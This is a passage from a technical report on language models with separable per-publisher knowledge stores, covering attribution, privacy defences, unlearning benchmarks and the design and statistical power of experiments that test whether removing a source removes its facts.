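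When a model with a separable architecture answers from memory, it answers from the shared part. Citing a publisher's store would then credit the publisher for a fact that the model would have stated without the store. Sources can also influence an answer without being cited. In a single example from *ProvenAI* (2026), removing any one of seven uncited documents changed either the answer or its citations, while one of the cited documents had little influence. *OmniTrace* (2026) traced a model's computation during generation to identify the passages it used, then compared them with the passages it cited. On questions about documents, hiding the traced passages affected the output 1.7 times as much as hiding the same number of cited ones.

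### Sharing credit between sources

Removing a source and running the question again gives better evidence than a citation, but it doesn't always divide the credit sensibly among the sources. In the Lind example, the system gives Bergen a probability of 10% when guessing and 100% when it has both the register and the newspaper. Removing either source drops the probability back to 10%, so the two effects add up to 180 points, even though the sources together raised it by only 90.

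One way to divide the 90 points is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It adds the sources one at a time, records how much each one improves the answer, and averages these improvements over every possible order. The table shows how both measures change when a second paper copies the newspaper's article.

| Sources available | Points lost if each is removed alone | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
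| Register, newspaper | 90, 90 | 45, 45 |
| Register, newspaper, copying paper | 90, 0, 0 | 60, 15, 15 |

With the copy present, removing the newspaper changes nothing, so a payment based on removal would give it zero. The Shapley value gives it 15 points, down from 45, and gives the copying paper the same. Another reasonable rule would pay 45 points for each of the two facts and split the 45 for the newspaper's fact between the two papers, giving each 22.5. All three rules use the same measurements, so choosing between them means deciding what the payment is for, such as original reporting or being available when the user asks.

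Real collections of facts can have many such alternatives. For more than half of the facts in Wu and colleagues' invented families, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose removal would prevent the deduction, so no single set is the fact's only support.

The shared part complicates this further because it can duplicate what a store supplies. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect when a model was answering from memory by removing one passage at a time, but the method did only slightly to moderately better than chance. One likely reason is that removing a passage changes little if the model can also recall the fact.

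### What the defences protect

OpenMined proposes several techniques for protecting data in such a system and distinguishes between protecting the inputs and protecting the outputs. Some of the strongest protections apply only to the inputs.

| Defence | Route it covers | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting identifiers from the store | Phone numbers and similar details in answers | Secrets that software can't recognise |
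| Differentially private retrieval | What answers reveal about one record or source | Facts that many records share |
| Query limits | One user assembling a secret from many answers | Users who pool their answers |
| Access controls on embeddings | Outsiders rebuilding text from vectors | Text, to anyone who may read the vectors |
| Secure enclaves and encrypted computation | Other parties reading data during computation | Whatever the answer reveals |

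A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Encrypted computation lets computers work on data they can't read, for example by splitting each number into random-looking shares. Suppose one hospital has 30 cases of a disease and another has 12. The first splits 30 into 71 and −41, and the second splits 12 into −25 and 37. One server adds 71 and −25 to get 46, and the other adds −41 and 37 to get −4. These two results add up to the total, 42.

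Neither server learns either hospital's figure, but the first hospital can subtract its own 30 from the total of 42 and learn that the other has 12. The answer reveals the number even though the computation was private. Similarly, a language model running in an enclave can reveal a patient's phone number by including it in a reply.

Differential privacy limits what answers reveal, and OpenMined suggests it for retrieval as well as training. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the protection accounts for what accumulates across queries. But a source store exists to supply facts that perhaps only one source has, and source-level differential privacy hides those facts. It suits questions such as how common a side effect is across many hospitals. If a fact comes from one publisher's article, the owner has to decide who may see it.

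"Private retrieval" can also mean hiding the query from the owner of the store. This protects a user who searches for a disease, but the owner can no longer refuse a query because of its content. The owner can still limit how many queries each user makes, but a strict limit also stops honest users who have many questions.

None of these defences keeps copies, mislabelled text or deducible facts out of the shared part, and none makes a model's citations faithful. Enclaves can partly help with attribution by producing a signed proof of which program ran. If that program records every store it opens, an owner can verify that an answer didn't draw on its store. The record can't show how much an opened store contributed, or whether the shared part had already learned the same fact.

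## Which experiments would test the hypothesis?

The most direct test would use invented facts. Researchers would decide how many sources state each fact, train a separable model on all the sources, remove one source, and check what the model still knows. Because they wrote every copy of each fact, they would know exactly what the model should lose when a source is removed, which is rarely possible with real news stories. Much of this design can be taken from unlearning benchmarks, but a model can do well on several of them without having lost the knowledge it was supposed to forget.

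### Three predictions that could fail

OpenMined says that its three assumptions need empirical validation but doesn't say which results would refute them. The table suggests a test for each.

| Assumption | Manipulation | Comparison model | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General separability | Switch off every source store | A model trained without the single-source facts, and an ordinary model trained on everything | The shared part knows single-source facts better than the first model, or reasons clearly worse than the second |
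| Source-specific separability | Switch off one source's store | A filtered model trained without that source | The separable model still knows facts that only this source stated, or has lost facts that other sources state |
| Synthesizability | Put the two facts that a question needs in different stores | The same system with both facts in one store | Accuracy falls clearly, or the cost of answering rises steeply with the number of stores |

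The first two assumptions each need two failure conditions, because a model could easily avoid just one. A shared part that had learned nothing would leak nothing but could not reason, while an ordinary model would reason well but know every source's facts. Researchers would also have to define "clearly" before training, for example as a difference of more than three percentage points, because choosing the limit afterwards would let them call almost any result a success.

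An experiment on synthesizability should not use a perfect score as its baseline, because Balesni and colleagues found that models can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the same weights.

### Planting facts and rules

One experiment could use training text from 2,000 simulated publishers, each with the same amount of ordinary text. The researchers would add sentences such as "Orla Venn was born in Tesk", choosing each birthplace at random from ten invented towns. A model that has never seen the fact would pick the right town 10% of the time on average, however it guesses. Some facts would go to one publisher and others to 10, 100 or 1,000. A hundred of the publishers would each get 20 facts that appear nowhere else.

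A fact that 1,000 publishers state will normally also appear more often than a fact from one publisher. To separate the effect of the number of publishers from the effect of repetition, the researchers should repeat some single-publisher facts 1,000 times each in that publisher's own text. This test would also show whether a privacy filter protects whole sources or only single records.

The number of wordings matters too, because Behnia and colleagues' models sometimes failed to recall a fact outside the few contexts in which they had learned it. Every planted fact should therefore appear in, say, ten wordings, even if only one publisher states it. Otherwise the shared part might seem to have excluded a fact that the model never learned in a usable form.

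The researchers would plant invented rules in stories from the same numbers of publishers. One rule might be that in the country of Marn, a debt passes to the debtor's oldest cousin. The stories would show the rule applied to different families. To test the model, the researchers would describe a new family in the prompt and ask who has to pay.

Testing rules as well as invented facts would distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. If training sorts information by how many sources carry it, the shared part should contain the facts and rules that 1,000 publishers have in common, but none that come from a single publisher. If training separates skills from facts, the shared part should contain all the rules, even those from one publisher, and none of the invented facts, even those from 1,000.

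The invented text should be in the training data from the start. Models learn the facts in TOFU, the set of invented authors from the Cornell deletion tests, through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found signs that unlearning looks more robust when tested on fine-tuned facts than it is for facts learned in pretraining. Small models would make pretraining cheaper. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports pretraining four versions of GPT-2, with 20 to 210 million weights, on synthetic biographies. According to *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers have since 2023 used such biographies to study how models acquire knowledge.

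### Removing one publisher

The researchers delete one publisher's store and train a filtered model with the same starting weights and data order but without that publisher's text. Both models should score about 10% on the facts that only this publisher stated. On facts that 10 or more publishers state, the separable model should do as well as the filtered model, which still learned them from the others. A lower score would mean that the deletion had also removed other publishers' contributions, as deletion in GRAM did when half the labels were missing. A second filtered model with different starting weights would show how much two filtered models can differ by chance.

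The closest published design is the *DUSK* benchmark (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). They invented 120 professors, with 20 questions about each, and wrote five documents in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document has 12 more that appear nowhere else. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on all five documents, then tried nine unlearning methods for removing one of them. The table shows how closely the answers matched the right ones, with the range across the nine methods in the last row.

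| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts in one remaining document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Filtered model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| After unlearning | 24.3–55.1 | 33.5–74.0 | 50.7–69.6 |

No method came close to the filtered model. Some of the damage to the remaining facts occurred because Jeung and colleagues designed the experiment to continue unlearning until the score in the last column fell below 70. But every method still left much of the removed document's knowledge at that point, so stopping earlier would probably have left even more.

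*DUSK* has only two levels of sharing and no invented rules, and all nine methods it tests try to repair an ordinary model after training. A separable model with one store for each document could go through the same test, and its results would be directly comparable with those of the nine methods.

### Four ways to measure what remains

The simplest way to measure recall is to give the model the start of a removed sentence and check how it continues. Many benchmarks, including *DUSK*, score answers with ROUGE, which counts the words they share with the correct answer. A model that writes "Orla Venn was born in Dorrick" may get the birthplace wrong and still match five of the six words. To see how much this matters, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 models with a set of TOFU facts and 30 without them. For a random pair with one model from each group, the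 model that learned the facts gets the higher ROUGE score only 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Multiple-choice questions with randomly drawn answers avoid this problem.

**Paraphrased recall.** A model may fail a question in its original wording but answer it when it is reworded. Dorna and colleagues cite work in which paraphrasing raised scores on supposedly removed knowledge tenfold. Changing the type of question can have a similar effect. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books through training on sentence completions but still answered multiple-choice questions about them. Metrics can also count sensitive information as gone when the model has only rephrased it, which *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls "spurious unlearning". The test therefore needs new wordings and several kinds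 of question, none of which the developers have seen.

**Speed of relearning.** Researchers train the separable model on some of the removed facts and measure how quickly it recovers. If it needs 50 steps and the filtered model needs 200, the separable model's weights probably still held something useful. Without the filtered model for comparison, the 50 steps would be hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger criticise earlier relearning tests for lacking a reliable baseline. Both models should also get the same extra training, because even unrelated text can raise the score. *BLUR* (2025) reports small improvements after training on Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text.

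Another problem with relearning is that the extra training can teach the model the facts again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) makes this objection to many tests and recommends adding as little information as possible. Deeb and Roger avoid the problem by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts (628 in their experiments) and testing it on others (157) that can't be guessed from them. For knowledge from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried that had left the model's other abilities largely intact, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. In the planted-fact experiment, random birthplaces make the facts independent, so the researchers could reteach half of a publisher's facts and test the other half.

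**Reasoning over newly supplied facts.** The researchers describe new families in the prompt and ask the model to apply the invented rules. They should also include ordinary logic problems, because a model that has lost the Marn rule should still be able to reason. The score for each rule should match the filtered model's. If a rule came only from the withdrawn publisher, the model should no longer be able to apply it from memory, but should follow it when the prompt states it. This case tests whether a store can supply a method that the shared part never learned.

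### How a model can pass without forgetting

Thaker and colleagues solved TOFU almost perfectly without changing any weights. Their filter searches each question and answer for the full names of the authors to be forgotten, and refuses if it finds one. It refused 99.7–100% of the questions about those authors and let through all the correct answers about others. A publisher would gain little from this, since the model would still contain all the knowledge and could use it in answers that didn't mention the name. The researchers should therefore switch off all such filters before testing a separable model, and include questions that describe a person without naming them.

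Most benchmarks also test removed and retained knowledge separately. Thaker and colleagues combined two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. One unlearned model refused both, and another answered both correctly. In another test, they replaced one wrong option in ordinary multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text used for unlearning. The accuracy of a model treated with RMU fell nearly to chance, although the replacement should have made no difference.

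Testing a separable model requires the same kind of mixed question, with one fact from the withdrawn publisher and one from a publisher that remains. If the router, or the rule that opens the stores, assigns the whole prompt to one publisher, the model will fail on one of the two facts.

### How small a leak would show?

Now suppose the researchers withdraw each of the 100 publishers in turn and ask about its 20 facts, with ten possible answers each. That gives 2,000 questions. If nothing leaks, the expected score is 10%, and the standard error, which measures how far the score typically varies by luck, is

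√(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,000) = 0.0067, or 0.67 percentage points

Without a leak, scores rarely differ from 10% by more than about two standard errors, or 1.3 points. An average leak of 1.3 points would push the score past that threshold only about half the time. The leak has to be about 1.9 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Each publisher has only 20 questions, so the standard error for a single publisher is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 20) = 0.067, or 6.7 points. A leak of 10 points raises the expected number of right answers from 2 to 4, but a model gets 4 or more right 13% of the time without a leak. If the researchers require 5 right answers before they call it a leak, they will catch a 10-point leak only 37% of the time.

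The average can hide a severe leak of one owner's data. If the model still knows all 20 facts from one publisher and none from the other 99, the average score is 10.9%, which is well within the range expected from guessing. The developer could truthfully report no significant leakage, although one publisher's withdrawal had failed completely. A hospital deciding whether to contribute needs to know how badly its own data could leak, which an average across owners doesn't show.

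Reporting the highest of the 100 scores doesn't solve the problem, because some publishers will score high by luck. Even if nothing leaks, there is about a 68% chance that at least one publisher gets 6 or more answers right out of 20. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the researchers would have to require 8 right answers, and a publisher with a 10-point leak would reach that only 3% of the time.

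Testing more facts would help, but detecting a 10-point leak 80% of the time under this stricter rule takes about 200 facts per publisher. Making the answers harder to guess takes less work. With 1,000 possible answers instead of ten, two right answers out of 20 are enough to indicate a leak, and a model that remembers a tenth of a publisher's facts would get at least two right about 61% of the time. Questions with ten options are still useful for detecting partial knowledge, because a model that can rule out half of the towns will score 20%.

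These calculations assume that facts leak independently, but one mislabelled document could leak a dozen facts together. The researchers should therefore estimate the uncertainty from differences between publishers instead of treating every fact as separate evidence. They should also repeat the training with different random seeds, since a publisher's facts might stay confined in one run and leak in the next. These tests can't prove a limit on the worst case, however many are run. Source-level differential privacy can prove one for the shared part, but it reduces quality, as described earlier.

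### Does removing a named source change the answer?

If a system names its sources, the researchers can compare the names with the effects of removing stores. For any group of sources A, they calculate

effect of A = P(answer with all sources) − P(answer without the sources in A)

The experiments should remove each source alone and then several together. After each removal, they should measure the probability of the original answer, because a newly generated answer might differ only in wording.

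Suppose the system gives the right town a probability of 90% and names only publisher A. The table shows invented results for four situations that we can't distinguish from the names alone.

| Where the information is | Without A | Without B | Without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In A's store only | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| In A's store and in B's | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Half in A's store and half in B's | 10% | 10% | 10% |
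| In the shared part too | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The list of names is both correct and complete only in the first case. In the second case, the answer needs at least one of the two stores, while in the last it needs neither. Only removing both stores together distinguishes these two cases.

Ten sources can be combined in 1,024 ways, and a thousand sources have far too many combinations to test. With planted facts, the researchers know which publishers have the information and can test only those combinations. For real questions, two extra runs give a rough check. One run removes all the named sources, and the probability of the answer should fall. The other removes all the unnamed sources, and the model should still give the answer. The researchers should also remove some unnamed sources on the same subject, to see whether losing any relevant text has the same effect.

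These runs switch off stores without retraining, so they measure what the finished system depends on but can miss what the shared part learned from a source during training. For a few sources, the researchers should also train models without each source's data and check that the answers change in the same way as when its store is switched off.

### Which tests have researchers done?

The table lists tests of systems described in earlier sections. A blank means no published result is known, though someone may still have run the test.

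| System | Comparison with a filtered model | Attempt to recover knowledge | Individual facts | Knowledge that should remain | Missing labels | Questions that need two sources | Named sources checked by removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | Text prediction | Fine-tuning | | General text and kept topics | Half of all labels | | |
| SGTM | Text prediction | Fine-tuning | | Other topics | Unlabelled Spanish stories | | |
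| NULLs | Wikipedia facts, Harry Potter | Fine-tuning | Wikipedia facts | Facts in several articles | | | |
| CORTEX | | | | Five other domains | | | |
| FlexOlmo | | Text extraction, expert on | | Other tasks | | | |
| Co-LMLM | Invented authors | | Invented authors | Other material | | | |
| Apple's memory bank | | | Atomic numbers | | | | |
| Engram | | | Trivia | Reading comprehension | | | |
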